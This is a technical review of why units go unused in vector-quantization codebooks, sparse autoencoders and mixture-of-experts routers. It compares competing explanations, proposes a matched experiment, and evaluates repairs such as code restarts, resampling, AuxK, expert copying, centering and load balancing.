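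For experts, there are two alternatives to this hypothesis. The first is that every expert can hold the common content, instead of a committee. If the weights $g_i$ sum to one and each expert's output includes the same vector $c$, the layer's output includes $c$ whichever experts the router picks. Capacity is then wasted on redundant copies, and load balancing may favour this arrangement because it discourages committees. The second is that the router picks the same experts only because their scores share an offset, whether or not they hold common content. Hernanz's experiment fits this explanation, since centering the first router's inputs removed its early overload.

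An ablation on language models could separate these explanations by training four versions from the same starting weights, with and without a shared expert and with and without centered router inputs. Each shared expert would replace one routed selection to keep the number of active parameters the same. If the committees form because some experts have to handle common content, adding a shared expert should shrink them even when the router's inputs are centered. Centering alone should shrink them if the cause is the offset in the scores. Measuring the similarity of the experts' outputs would show whether the common content had instead spread to all of them.

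The matching test for SAEs would start the bias at the mean in one run, and in another also add a small linear part that is always on. Centering should remove the unpaired latents that align with the mean, and the linear part should remove the antipodal pairs. A third run should replace the linear part with ordinary latents that have the same number of parameters, to check that any gain in the concepts found comes from moving common content out of the latents rather than from the extra parameters. In codebooks, adding a shared vector to every code should change little once the codes have reached the data. Huh and colleagues found a large gain from a shared position and scale, but those also moved unselected codes during training, so the gain doesn't show that common content had been using up codes.

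## Does one mechanism explain all three?

The evidence for starvation comes mostly from routers, the evidence for bad starting positions mostly from SAEs, and the evidence for encoder drift mostly from codebooks. A single mechanism would have to explain why units stop being used and why they stay unused in all three kinds of layer. Writing the layers in a common form shows how much they could share.

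### One formula for the three layers

Each layer returns a weighted sum over the set $S(x)$ of units it selects (an SAE also adds its shared bias):

$$y = \sum_{i \in S(x)} a_i(x)\, f_i(x)$$

| Layer | Units selected | Weight $a_i(x)$ | Contribution $f_i(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codebook | One | Always 1 | The code $e_i$ |
| SAE | Several | The activation $z_i$ | The decoder column $d_i$ |
| MoE layer | Several | The router weight $g_i$ | The expert's output $E_i(x)$ |

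Using a codebook is sparse coding with one active unit, whose weight is fixed. An MoE layer is a dictionary whose entries are functions. If each expert returned its own fixed vector whatever the input, the layer would be an ordinary dictionary with the router weights as activations.

An SAE latent is also a very small expert. It contributes $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot (x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_i)\, d_i$, which is the output of a feed-forward network with one hidden neuron. An expert with $m$ ReLU neurons and two weight matrices computes a sum of $m$ such terms, so it amounts to a block of $m$ latents that the router switches on or off together. Experts in current models multiply the outputs of two sets of neurons, so they fit this description less exactly. These identities are inferences from the layers' definitions.

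The formula leaves out two differences that matter for collapse. One is where $x$ comes from, and therefore whether the inputs drift. The other is what the layer is trained to output. A codebook or an SAE reconstructs its own input, so badly reconstructed inputs show where another unit would help. An expert has no such target, because its best output depends on the rest of the model.

### Designs that combine two of the layers

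In VQMoE, which Do, Pham and colleagues introduced in *On the Role of Discrete Representation in Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2024), a codebook does part of the routing. Each token takes two paths, and a small gate weighs the results:

$$y = g_c(x)\, y_{\mathrm{MoE}}(x) + g_d(x)\, E_{k \bmod N}(e_k)$$

The first path is an ordinary MoE layer. In the second, the layer finds the code $e_k$ nearest to the token and sends that code, instead of the token, to expert $k \bmod N$, where $N$ is the number of experts. Apart from the gate's scaling, the second path can therefore return only as many different vectors as there are codes, so it is in effect a codebook whose entries the experts compute.

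VQMoE worked best with as many codes as experts. Each expert then depends on a single code, so a dead code leaves an expert idle on that path. With four codes per expert, an expert would go idle there only if all four died. The design would suit a study of the two kinds of collapse together, but Do and colleagues had another aim. They use "representation collapse" both for idle experts and for experts that become alike, and their main evidence on it is a two-dimensional plot, which doesn't show how many experts are idle. Text prediction improved slightly, with the larger model reaching a perplexity of 32.0 on a collection of Wikipedia articles, compared with 32.3 with an ordinary router.

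Their analysis also contains a version of the drift argument for routers. They assume that the router's expert vectors settle long before the attention layers that produce the token vectors. The token vectors therefore keep moving after the expert vectors have stopped, and some end up closer to a different expert. As with codes, losing some inputs this way doesn't by itself leave an expert idle.

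Switch SAEs combine the other pair. Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, divided an SAE's latents among several small SAEs and trained a router to pick one of them for each activation:

$$\hat{x} = p_{i^*}(x)\, E_{i^*}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

Here $i^*$ is the small SAE with the highest router probability $p_i$, and each $E_i$ keeps only its $k$ largest latents. This design was meant to save computation, since the layer scores only one group of latents. The experiments also come close to a controlled test of how a router affects a dictionary. Mudide and colleagues trained Switch and TopK SAEs with the same 24,576 latents on the same frozen GPT-2 activations. In the Switch SAEs, 5 to 10% of latents had a neighbour with a decoder similarity above 0.9, compared with practically none in the TopK SAEs. The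 Switch SAEs also had worse reconstruction.

Redundancy probably rose because the small SAEs had to duplicate shared concepts, as in *Beyond Redundancy*. The router did not cause the rise by giving latents less training. With 16 small SAEs of 1,536 latents each, $k = 64$ and an even load, each SAE runs on one activation in 16, and its average latent is active for 64/1,536 of those. The average latent is therefore active for 0.26% of all activations, exactly as in a single TopK SAE with 24,576 latents and the same $k$.

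In *The Router Already Knows*, Bistras and Johnson (2026) reused the router of a trained MoE model instead of training a new one. They gave each of the 128 experts in one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B its own dictionary of 512 latents, used only when that expert runs. These dictionaries explained 51.8% of the variance in the experts' outputs, compared with 38.7% in a control that randomly reassigned experts to dictionaries for every text sequence. Each control dictionary received as much data on average, so the difference came from which data it received. Consistent inputs therefore matter as well as frequent ones, which fits the success of hash routing. However, part of the advantage arises because each expert's output lies in at most 704 of the model's 2,816 dimensions, so knowing the expert already narrows down where the output can be.

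No published study seems to compare collapse in two or more of these layers under matched conditions. *Beyond Independent Optimization* (Gor, Dave and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, but it is a survey that discusses codebook collapse and expert collapse without an experiment. It describes a loop in which frequently used code vectors grow longer and are therefore selected for more inputs. This loop fits a router better than a nearest-neighbour codebook. Doubling the length of a router row doubles its scores, but a code vector pointing in the same direction as an input scores highest when the two have equal length, and lengthening the code vector further lowers its score.

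### What each explanation predicts

Four questions help distinguish the explanations: when units die, whether the inputs are fixed, which single change prevents the deaths, and how dead units become active again. The table combines the answers.

| Explanation | Codebook | SAE | MoE layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starvation | Predicts that codes drop out even on fixed data with a good start. Disagrees: they stayed in use. It does explain why dead codes stay dead. | Predicts deaths during training only. Partly agrees: a strong L1 penalty kills latents later, but many are dead at the start. | Predicts that a small early lead grows. Agrees for many routers without balancing, though suppressed experts often recovered. |
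| Starting geometry | Predicts that codes far from fixed data go unused. Agrees, but some codes die after a good start. | Predicts deaths before training, more of them at high γ, and a cure by centering. Agrees in nearly every model. | Predicts an early overload that centering removes. Agrees in one study of small models. Counts of experts idle at the start are missing. |
| Encoder drift | Predicts more deaths with a faster encoder. Agrees for large codebooks with long vectors, but short codes survived. | Predicts no deaths, because the inputs are fixed. Disagrees: latents die anyway. | Predicts that experts lose tokens as the inputs move. Tokens do switch experts, but nobody has shown that this leaves experts idle. |
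| Redundancy under full use | Predicts lost quality although all codes are in use. Agrees: codes can fill very few dimensions. | Predicts live latents that add little. Agrees in some SAEs, especially those with a router. | Predicts that masking busy experts changes little. Agrees in the lower layers of very sparse models. |

The timing of the deaths is the hardest fact for any single mechanism to explain. Simon and colleagues found about 98% of latents dead on AlphaFold3 before the first training step, so neither missing gradients nor drift could have caused this. Bad starting positions explain that result, but not the one in Huh and colleagues' image classifier, where all codes were in use at the start and fewer than half were after one update.

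Drift can't explain unused capacity in SAEs, because their inputs are fixed. Codebooks can also collapse without drift, since codes that started away from fixed artificial data stayed unused. Drift can still be enough to cause collapse under some conditions, as Lu and colleagues showed by raising only the encoder's learning rate.

Centering is the most informative single change because it leaves the training rule unchanged. Unselected latents in a centered SAE still get no gradient, but far fewer latents are never selected. There is no equally clean test for codebooks on real data, because the losses that keep codes in use usually act on several possible causes at once.

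The three kinds of layer are most alike in how dead units return, which usually requires something other than the dead unit to change. A latent comes back when stronger latents weaken or the shared bias moves. A code comes back when competing codes move away or when the builder resets it, as Reyhanian and Wiskott did. The suppressed experts in Xu and colleagues' language model recovered on their own, but they were probably still receiving a few tokens and so were not fully dead.

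Redundancy is a separate problem because it concerns live units. Full use doesn't guarantee a better result than severe collapse. Lu and colleagues trained the same image generator on top of several codebooks and measured FID, the counterpart of rFID for generated images. The FID was 20.11 with SimVQ, which had used all of its codes in their reconstruction tests, and 19.57 with VQGAN, which had used only 1.4%. Such a small gap may be noise with 5,000 generated images, but SimVQ's extra codes brought no visible benefit in this test.

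### What starts death and what makes it last

The argument for a single mechanism is that unused units stay unused for the same reason in all three layers. An unselected unit gets no gradient from the output to correct the fault that keeps it unselected. The clearest confirmation is Simon and colleagues' frozen-bias experiment, in which no latent with a permanently negative score recovered.

But a cause of persistence doesn't determine how many units die. A simple model, which is not from any of the papers, separates the two. Let $F$ be the share of dead units, $\kappa$ the rate at which live units die and $\rho$ the rate at which dead ones return:

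$$\frac{dF}{dt} = \kappa\,(1 - F) - \rho F$$

If death is permanent, $\rho = 0$ and the solution is

$$F(t) = 1 - (1 - F_0)\,e^{-\kappa t}$$

where $F_0$ is the share already dead at the start. With $F_0 = 0.98$ and no further deaths, 98% of units stay dead. With $F_0 = 0$ and one live unit in 10,000 dying per step, 63% are dead after 10,000 steps. If $F_0$ and $\kappa$ are both zero, every unit survives. Death is equally permanent in all three cases, and the outcomes range from no dead units to nearly all of them.

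Starting geometry mainly sets $F_0$. Drift, sparsity penalties and large learning rates raise $\kappa$, and the missing gradient keeps $\rho$ low. These causes can overlap. For example, a large mean also lowers $\rho$ in an SAE because the shared bias learns the mean slowly. Real rates also change during training. Still, the model explains how the same training rule can leave no latents dead on GPT-2 but most of them dead on AlphaFold3.

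Starvation can itself raise $\kappa$ if small leads grow, as in Kiselev's two-expert model. But the losing expert in that model declines while it can still be selected, so a complete lack of gradient does not start the decline. In a similar case with a trained model, *More Experts, Worse Dynamics* (2026) used soft routing among four experts to predict signals that alternate between chaotic, oscillating and noisy segments, and the router still assigned most time steps to one expert.

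An expert can also fall out of use because the others are better. Xu and colleagues prove that when the experts are fixed, gradient descent can drive an expert's weight toward zero if the best mixture doesn't need that expert. Suppose one expert outputs 0, another outputs 1 and the target is 1.5. The best mixture puts all its weight on the second expert, so the first loses weight even though it has a gradient throughout. This is the right result for the experts as they are, and it wastes capacity only if the first expert could have learned something useful later.

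The unified answer also misses units that the layer selects but doesn't need, and redundancy has its own way of lasting. Take two selected experts whose softmax weights $g_1$ and $g_2$ sum to one. If $s_1$ is the first expert's score, then

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial s_1} = g_1 g_2\,\big(E_1(x) - E_2(x)\big)$$

When the two outputs are equal, the derivative is zero, so the router gets no training signal to favor either expert for any token. Both experts keep training, but little makes them diverge. This is an inference from the softmax, but it agrees with *When Does Sparse Routing Help?* (2026), a statistical analysis of how well data can identify individual experts. If two experts predict nearly the same thing wherever both are active, changes in their functions and weights can partly cancel, which makes the experts hard to tell apart.

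A lack of gradient is therefore a good common explanation of why dead units stay dead, but not of why they die, and it explains little about redundancy.

### An experiment that would decide it

The existing evidence comes from layers that differ in data, size, optimizer and loss at once. A matched experiment would train a codebook, an SAE and an MoE layer to reconstruct the same artificial vectors, each a sum of a few known directions. Each layer would have 1,024 units and select one per input; a second series could let the SAE and the MoE layer select eight. The experts should be small networks with a few neurons each, because one wide expert could reconstruct every vector. With one expert per input, the router needs a softmax over all experts before selection so that it gets a gradient.

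Three settings would then vary independently.

**Mean offset.** A constant vector added to every input sets γ to 0, 1, 5 or 15.

**Drift.** Slowly rotating the inputs simulates a changing encoder, with speeds varied from zero upward. If the rotation leaves the mean in place, it doesn't change γ, so rotation speed and γ can be varied independently. Stopping the rotation halfway through training would show whether dead units become active again once the inputs stop changing.

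**Hardness of selection.** The layer always outputs the hard selection $y_{\mathrm{hard}}$, but unselected units get an adjustable share $h$ of the gradient they would have in a soft mixture $y_{\mathrm{soft}}$ of all units:

$$\tilde{y} = y_{\mathrm{hard}} + h\,\big(y_{\mathrm{soft}} - \mathrm{sg}[y_{\mathrm{soft}}]\big)$$

The term in brackets is zero in the forward pass, so $h$ affects training without changing the output for given weights. All units get a gradient from this term at $h = 1$, but unselected units get none at $h = 0$. For the SAE, the soft mixture must also leave out the ReLU, or latents with negative scores would still get no gradient.

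Testing the three layers with four offsets, four speeds, three values of $h$ and five random seeds takes 720 runs in total, which is feasible at this size. Each run should record which units are dead before the first step and track each of them, to estimate $F_0$, $\kappa$ and $\rho$. Removing live units one at a time and measuring the rise in error would show redundancy.

A decomposition from Xu and colleagues can show why a unit gained or lost inputs. If a router row changes from $r_i$ to $r_i'$ while the token vector changes from $x$ to $x'$, the score changes by

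$$\Delta s_i = (r_i' - r_i)\cdot x + r_i' \cdot (x' - x)$$

The first term comes from changes to the router as it learns, and the second from changes in the input. The same split works for an SAE's encoder rows. It also works for codes if we add the change in $-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert e_i\rVert^2$.

The decisive runs have no offset and no drift. If the missing gradient causes units to die as well as keeping them dead, many units in these runs should die at $h = 0$ and survive at $h = 1$, in all three layers. If it only keeps dead units dead, few should die at either value. In that case, offset should raise $F_0$, drift should raise $\kappa$, and $h$ should mainly change how many units return. Existing results suggest the second outcome for SAEs and codebooks, but the question is open for MoE layers. A high $h$ might also turn dead units into redundant ones, since units that all learn from the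 same inputs can become alike.

A rotation can't respond to dead codes, so these runs would not test the feedback loop that Lu and colleagues propose, in which a worse codebook makes the encoder drift more. Testing that loop would require a second stage that replaces the rotation with a real encoder whose learning rate can be varied independently.

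## Which repairs for unused units carry over?

Developers can revive a dead unit without knowing why it died. Because the unit gets no gradient through the layer's output, a repair has to move it directly, train it with an extra loss, or change parameters it shares with live units. Researchers developed most of these repairs for a single kind of layer, and few have tried them on another.

### Restarting codes

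The simplest repair gives a dead code a new position. Jukebox, a music generator that OpenAI released in 2020, tracks the average use of each code during training and resets any code below a threshold to a random encoder output from the current batch. According to Reyhanian and Wiskott, the audio codec SoundStream starts with K-means on early encoder outputs and similarly replaces inactive codes at intervals.

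A code equal to an encoder output is at distance zero from it, so no other code can be closer. The layer will select that code and start training it unless the encoder changes too much before the next batch.

Reyhanian and Wiskott reset each dead code to an average of recent outputs, which does not guarantee that the code will be used. Suppose the outputs form two tight groups around −1 and 1, each with its own code. Their average is near 0, and a new code there would not be the closest code to any output. On ImageNet, resets still reduced the reconstruction error of both a model with one grid of codes and a hierarchical model that adds a second, coarser grid with its own codebook. With all their repairs in place and equal codebook budgets, the two models had similar signal-to-noise ratios. With 8,192 codes in total per model, the ratio was 35.3 decibels for the single grid and 35.8 for the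 hierarchy.

Restarts put codes back into use but don't restore lost dimensions, as the image experiments of Zhao, Karagodin and colleagues showed.

### Resampling latents and ghost gradients

Bricken and colleagues used a similar repair for SAEs in 2023, called *resampling*. At fixed points in training, they measured the SAE's loss $L(x)$ on a large sample of inputs and drew one input for each dead latent, with probability

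$$P(x) \propto L(x)^2$$

If one input has three times the loss of another, resampling is nine times as likely to pick it, whereas a random code restart tends to pick whatever is common in the batch. Resampling scales the chosen input to length 1 and uses it as the latent's decoder column. It uses a much shorter copy as the encoder row, so that the new latent doesn't disturb the others at first. It also sets the latent's bias to zero and clears the optimizer's running averages for that latent.

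A resampled latent can die again. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) resampled dead latents every 12,500 steps. Their comparison included a gated SAE, which computes whether a latent is active separately from how strongly it activates. In two of their settings, 63% and 84% of its 32,768 latents were dead despite the resampling. Resampling was therefore not sufficient, but the comparison doesn't show how much it helped, because every SAE in it used resampling.

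Wieciech and colleagues' own design lets activations be negative as well as positive. With half as many latents, fewer than 0.01% were dead in the same two settings, and reconstruction was at least as good. A likely reason is that a strongly negative score activates a latent in this design but switches it off in an ordinary SAE. The smaller dictionary may also have contributed. With the full number of latents, reconstruction collapsed in one setting. They prevented this by starting with small thresholds and resetting the thresholds of dead latents, a milder restart that leaves each latent's direction unchanged.

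In January 2024, researchers at Anthropic proposed *ghost gradients*, which train dead latents continuously instead of replacing them. The dead latents produce a second reconstruction, with an exponential in place of the ReLU:

$$\hat{e} = c \sum_{i\ \text{dead}} e^{u_i}\, d_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the latent's score and $d_i$ its decoder column, as before. The factor $c$ scales $\hat{e}$ to half the length of the remaining error $x - \hat{x}$, and an extra loss penalizes the difference between the two. The exponential has a positive slope everywhere, so even latents whose scores are negative on every input receive a gradient. That gradient may still be too weak for latents with scores far below zero. At a score of −10, the exponential is about 0.00005, so dead latents with scores near zero would dominate the sum.

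### AuxK

AuxK, which Gao and colleagues introduced for TopK SAEs, also trains dead latents on the remaining error, but only a limited number of them on each input. Let $A$ be the set of the $k_{\mathrm{aux}}$ dead latents with the highest scores, and $n_{\mathrm{dead}}$ the number of dead latents. In the version that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, describe, the extra loss is

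$$L_{\mathrm{aux}} = \alpha\, \min\!\Big(\frac{n_{\mathrm{dead}}}{k_{\mathrm{aux}}},\, 1\Big)\, \Big\lVert \mathrm{sg}[x - \hat{x}] - \sum_{i \in A} z_i\, d_i \Big\rVert^2$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the weight of the auxiliary loss, and the stop-gradient keeps this loss from changing the live latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set $k_{\mathrm{aux}}$ to half the input dimension. With 768 dimensions, $k_{\mathrm{aux}}$ is 384, so if 38 latents are dead, the second factor is 38/384 and reduces the loss to about a tenth.

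The dead latents in effect form a second SAE whose input is the error of the first. A latent that learns something useful there may score high enough to enter the ordinary top $k$. Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead latents without any repair. They reached 7% in their largest SAE by combining AuxK with initializing each encoder row as a copy of its decoder column. For comparison, they cite an Anthropic SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive.

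The effect on the death rate can be large but may matter little for the task, as a recent application shows. To search medical literature, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, trained SAEs with 9,216 latents on text embeddings from a Gemini model, which are vectors that each summarize a whole passage. They counted a latent as dead if it fired on none of the training passages or queries.

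| Active latents per text | Dead without AuxK | Dead with AuxK |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2,713 (29%) | 38 (0.4%) |
| 128 | 1,296 (14%) | 184 (2%) |

These are averages over three runs, and the 95% interval around 38 is ±116. Search quality did not improve. It stayed level on the training collection, and on five other collections it was level in seven of ten comparisons and lower in three, with the largest drop from 39.6 to 33.1 on a 100-point scale. One possible reason is that AuxK rewards reconstruction, and the details it recovers may not help match a question with an answer. Wang, Ge and colleagues had also found that latents revived by AuxK contributed little.

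AuxK can also leave latents almost dead. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial activations from 16,384 known features so that they could check what each latent had learned. With about 15 active latents per input, some SAEs kept many nearly dead latents despite AuxK. These latents fired occasionally, but far too rarely to avoid being counted as dead. AuxK could therefore still train them, so a missing gradient is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that training had settled into a poor local minimum.

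How well AuxK works also depends on which error it trains dead latents on. In a Matryoshka SAE, the first 128 latents must reconstruct the input on their own, and so must the first 512 and the first 2,048. Ordinary AuxK trains a dead latent among the first 128 on the error of the complete SAE, which is much smaller than the error those 128 leave on their own. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used a separate error for each group, fewer latents died and the live ones matched the true features better.

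Two other results from these tests suggest that prevention can be simpler than repair, and that live latents aren't necessarily good. SAEs with an L1 penalty had no problem with dead latents when the penalty was phased in gradually. *Matching pursuit* SAEs, which pick latents one at a time to match the remaining error, never had dead latents. They also reconstructed the activations best, but their latents matched the true features poorly.

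Simon and colleagues showed that in models with a large constant offset, AuxK can't reach latents whose scores are always negative.

### Why AuxK doesn't transfer directly

AuxK relies on units adding their contributions, which codes don't do. Suppose an encoder output is (10, 10) and its nearest code is (9, 10). The error is (1, 0), and a dead code trained to reproduce that error would move to (1, 0), far from the data. The dead code should instead move toward the poorly represented output, (10, 10). A restart does this in one jump, and the loss in *NSVQ* does it gradually.

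Experts do add their contributions, but the layer has no target output from which to compute an error. One substitute is to run an idle expert $j$ on some tokens and minimize

$$L_j = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y} \cdot E_j(x)$$

with the gradient of the main loss treated as a constant. This would push the expert's output in the direction that lowers the model's loss. The expression needs a limit on the output's size, because otherwise the expert could lower $L_j$ forever by growing. Cost is the other difficulty. An SAE computes every latent's score anyway, but in a layer that runs six of 384 experts, running six idle ones as well would double the experts' computation. Builders could limit this by applying the loss to a small share of tokens. The proposal is an inference from AuxK's formula, not a published method.

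### Why a copied expert differs from a copied code

Another way to repair a dead unit is to overwrite it with a copy of a live one. In a codebook, the copy becomes useful if it differs even slightly from the original. Suppose that encoder outputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and are all assigned to one code at 0.5. If a copy is added at 0.501, about half of the outputs are immediately assigned to it, because the boundary lies midway between the two codes. Training then moves the codes to about 0.25 and 0.75, and the mean squared error falls from 0.083 to 0.021.

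Changing an expert's weights slightly doesn't divide the tokens in this way, because the router scores tokens with its own rows. Let $J_i(x)$ be the matrix of derivatives of expert $i$'s output with respect to its parameters $\theta_i$. The gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i} = \sum_{x:\, i \in T(x)} g_i(x)\, J_i(x)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial y(x)}$$

where $T(x)$ is the set of experts selected for token $x$. Two copies have the same $J_i$. If they also receive the same tokens with the same weights $g_i$, their gradients are identical and they never separate. Even unequal weights may not help. If one copy always gets twice the weight of the other, its gradient is twice as large, but Adam divides by the gradient's recent size and gives both nearly the same step. The copies separate only if they receive different tokens, or if the ratio of their weights varies from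 token to token. The router has no reason to arrange this at first, since identical outputs give it no training signal to prefer either copy.

*Sparse upcycling*, which Komatsuzaki and colleagues introduced in 2022, turns a trained dense model into an MoE model by copying its feed-forward network into every expert. A randomly initialized router usually makes these identical copies diverge. The copies can become useful experts, since the method recovered most of the value of the dense model's training in language and vision models, according to *Reversible Foundations* (Shravan, 2026).

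Copying the router rows as well is riskier. Shravan grew a language model in stages to 120 billion parameters and cloned its experts until there were 460, with 12 selected per token. Within a few hundred steps, the number of dead experts rose from 27 to 168 because the router couldn't distinguish between the near-copies. Shravan's remedy was to select experts probabilistically early on, which gives each copy some tokens of its own. The evidence comes from one training run without a controlled comparison, and some claims in Shravan's report rest on unsaved session records.

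The shared direction of the token vectors may explain why near-copies die so quickly. If two router rows differ by a small random vector $\delta$, their scores differ by $\delta \cdot \mu + \delta \cdot (x - \mu)$. The first term is the same for every token, so it always favours the same copy. By the reasoning used for SAEs, it is typically γ times as large as the spread of the second term. If scores are normally distributed, one copy would typically outscore the other on about 79% of tokens at a γ of 0.8, the estimate for Hernanz's first router, and on 99.9% at a γ of 3. No one appears to have measured γ in Shravan's model.

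### Experts cloned from a video model

The most detailed account of copied experts failing is by Sha (2026), in *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Routing in Visual Diffusion Transformers*. Sha converted a dense video generator with about 5 billion parameters into an MoE model. Each of its 30 layers received two exact copies of the original feed-forward network as routed experts, a randomly initialized router and a shared expert that started close to zero. The outcome depended on the router:

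| Router | What happened to the copies |
|---|---|
| Linear | They stayed nearly identical, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 |
| Small nonlinear network | About a third of the layers came to use only one copy |
| Network that also attends to text and image features | About nine layers remained stuck, and one stuck layer recovered |

Sha raised the coefficient of the load-balancing loss as high as 0.2, but some layers still settled on one expert. The proposed explanation is that the router's softmax saturates, so the balancing gradient vanishes along with the rest of the router's gradient. The stuck layers were concentrated in layers 1 to 10 and 18 to 25. Gor and colleagues cite these results as evidence of the effects of weak balancing, which understates the problem.

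High similarity between the copies' weights doesn't show that the experts behave alike. If two copies of a weight vector each move by 5% of its length in unrelated directions, their cosine similarity is still about 0.998, but the experts could already behave differently. One-sided routing, where the layer uses only one expert, is a clearer failure. The layer loses the extra capacity that the conversion was meant to add, but it doesn't necessarily perform worse than the original, because the expert still in use began as a complete copy of it.

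Sha also found a numerical cause unrelated to routing. The bfloat16 number format, common in training, keeps only about three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so if an update is only 0.00001, rounding leaves the weight unchanged. Copies whose weights are stored in bfloat16 can therefore stay identical even when their gradients differ. Keeping the trainable weights in 32-bit precision solves this.

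Sha proposes that stuck experts will return once the shared expert has learned enough to take over part of their work. The recovery of a single layer is weak evidence for this. The experiments also cover only one base model with two routed experts per layer, and experts stay in use in other video models. In *VideoEditor-MoE* (2026), every expert stayed active in every setting, and the least-used ones still received 7.1% of selections in the feed-forward layers. That result is about expert use in general and doesn't test copying.

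Some developers avoid the problem by making the experts different from the start. Sha describes Mamoda2.5, a video model in which each of the 128 experts is initialized with a random sample of the dense network's neurons. An earlier method, Drop-Upcycling, re-initializes part of each copy at random. *DivMoE* (2026) builds experts from several dense models specialized in different domains, because the router's initial scores don't vary when all the experts come from a single source.

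All of these methods enlarge a model rather than revive experts that died during training. A closer counterpart to the code restart would point a dead expert's router row toward a token vector that the model handles badly, and replace the expert's weights with a copy of those of the expert now serving that token. The revived expert would perform well immediately and would soon diverge from the original because it would receive different tokens. Choosing the token is difficult because a high loss on a token doesn't show that this particular layer is at fault, whereas a high reconstruction error in an SAE does show that the SAE is at fault.

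### Could a shared map keep experts alive?

SimVQ keeps codes in use by computing all of them from one trained matrix, so each update moves the whole codebook. Gor and colleagues argue that this can't work for experts. They say the matrix helps by making the codes linearly independent, whereas routing depends on each batch of tokens, and no combination of tokens and expert weights can make the experts independent. They report no experiment on this.

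Their argument is weak on both counts. A space of 128 dimensions holds at most 128 linearly independent vectors, so independence can't explain why a codebook of 65,536 codes works. The choice of a code also depends on the batch, just as the choice of an expert does. Elsewhere in the survey, Gor and colleagues say that a method that assigns tokens using the eigenvectors of expert matrices guarantees that experts don't collapse. If so, a fixed geometry can help experts after all.

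The natural place for a shared map is the router. Let each row be $r_j = c_j W$, with a frozen random vector $c_j$ and a trained matrix $W$. If the layer selects expert $k$ for token $x$, and $a$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that expert's score, a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes every row by

$$\Delta r_j = -\eta\, a\,(c_j \cdot c_k)\, x$$

The rows of idle experts therefore do move. This benefit would disappear if the vectors $c_j$ were perpendicular, a strong form of independence, because $c_j \cdot c_k$ would then be zero for every other expert and nothing would be shared.

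The direction and size of the updates to idle units are better reasons to doubt the transfer. In SimVQ, the loss pulls codes toward the data, and the map moves idle codes with them. In a router, the gradient only raises or lowers the selected expert's score. An idle row moves in the same or the opposite direction depending on the sign of $c_j \cdot c_k$, and nothing moves it toward tokens for which its expert could be selected. The movement may also be tiny, since with random vectors of 4,096 dimensions, a typical idle row would move about 1.6% as far as the selected one, compared with 9% for SimVQ's 128 dimensions. Using vectors $c_j$ with fewer dimensions would make idle rows move more with the selected one but restrict how freely the rows can differ.

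A shared map in the router also leaves the idle expert's own weights untrained until the router sends it a token. Sharing some weights among all experts would train those weights, but it would make the experts more alike. The survey's argument doesn't establish its conclusion, though the conclusion may be right in practice.

### Centering and whitening outside SAEs

Mean-centering should help a codebook whose codes start far from the data. In the artificial test by Fang, Guo and colleagues, subtracting the mean would turn the shifted case, where the usual training methods failed, into the centered one, where they worked. In a real model the encoder keeps changing during training, so the layer would have to track a running mean, subtract it before choosing a code and add it back afterwards. Huh and colleagues use a similar method that gives all codes a shared position and scale, but it also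 moves unselected codes, so their results don't show whether centering alone would work.

Whitening is more doubtful for codebooks because it gives minor directions the same weight as major ones. For example, suppose two independent, normally distributed directions have variances of 1 and 0.01 and share a budget of four bits. In theory, the best division of the bits leaves a total squared error of 0.0125. Whitening gives each direction two bits, which leaves an error of about 0.063 once the data returns to its original scale, five times as much. Whitening might still help early in training, as an alternative to the warm-up of Zhao, Karagodin and colleagues, by ensuring that weak directions receive bits until the decoder has learned to use them.

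Hernanz's experiment shows that centering a router's inputs can remove an early overload. If each expert has its own bias, centering doesn't let a router represent any new routing rule, because $r_i \cdot (x - \mu) = r_i \cdot x - r_i \cdot \mu$, and the bias can supply the last term. Whitening is similarly equivalent to changing the router's rows. Both repairs therefore change only where training starts and how fast it moves in each direction, which can matter a great deal for experts that would otherwise receive no tokens early on.

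### The repairs compared

In the table, "prediction" marks an inference from the layers' formulas without a direct experiment behind it.

| Repair | Codebook | SAE | MoE layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart on data | Works: more codes in use and lower error, but few dimensions may remain | Mixed: most latents were still dead in some settings | Prediction: could work if both the router row and the weights change |
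| Train on the remaining error | Prediction: fails, because codes don't add | Works against many deaths, but fails at high γ and may not help the task | Prediction: possible with a substitute for the error, at a high cost |
| Copy a live unit | Works in *NSVQ*, combined with a loss that moves unselected codes | Prediction: exact copies stay identical | Mixed: upcycled copies can become useful, but some stay alike or die |
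| Shared map | Works on images, but failed on one speech dataset | Prediction: would move dead latents, but not necessarily above zero | Prediction: little benefit |
| Mean-centering | Prediction: helps when codes start far from the data | Works in nearly every model tested | Works against early overload in one study of small models |
| Whitening | Prediction: higher error, with a possible benefit early in training | Works against initial deaths, but gives minor directions too much weight | Prediction: changes only the start and speed of training |

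## Does forcing equal use carry over?

Load balancing pushes all units toward equal use throughout training so that none should die, whereas restarts and AuxK act on units that have already died. Load balancing is routine for experts and much rarer for latents.

Developers balance use across experts partly because rarely used experts train poorly, and partly because, when experts run on different processors, the others must wait for the busiest one. Lewis, Bhosale and colleagues (2021) add in *BASE Layers* that an overloaded processor can run out of memory. Codes and latents are single vectors that usually share a processor, so using them equally saves no time.

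### An extra loss for uneven load

*Switch Transformers* (2021) merged two earlier balancing terms into one loss that many models still use. For a batch of tokens, let $f_i$ be the share of selections that go to expert $i$, and $P_i$ the average probability that the router's softmax gives it. Then

$$L_{\mathrm{bal}} = \alpha N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

Under equal use, every $f_i$ and $P_i$ is $1/N$ and the sum of the products $f_i P_i$ is $1/N$, so the factor $N$ keeps the loss at $\alpha$ for any number of experts. The paper uses $\alpha = 0.01$, chosen after a sweep from 0.1 to 0.00001.

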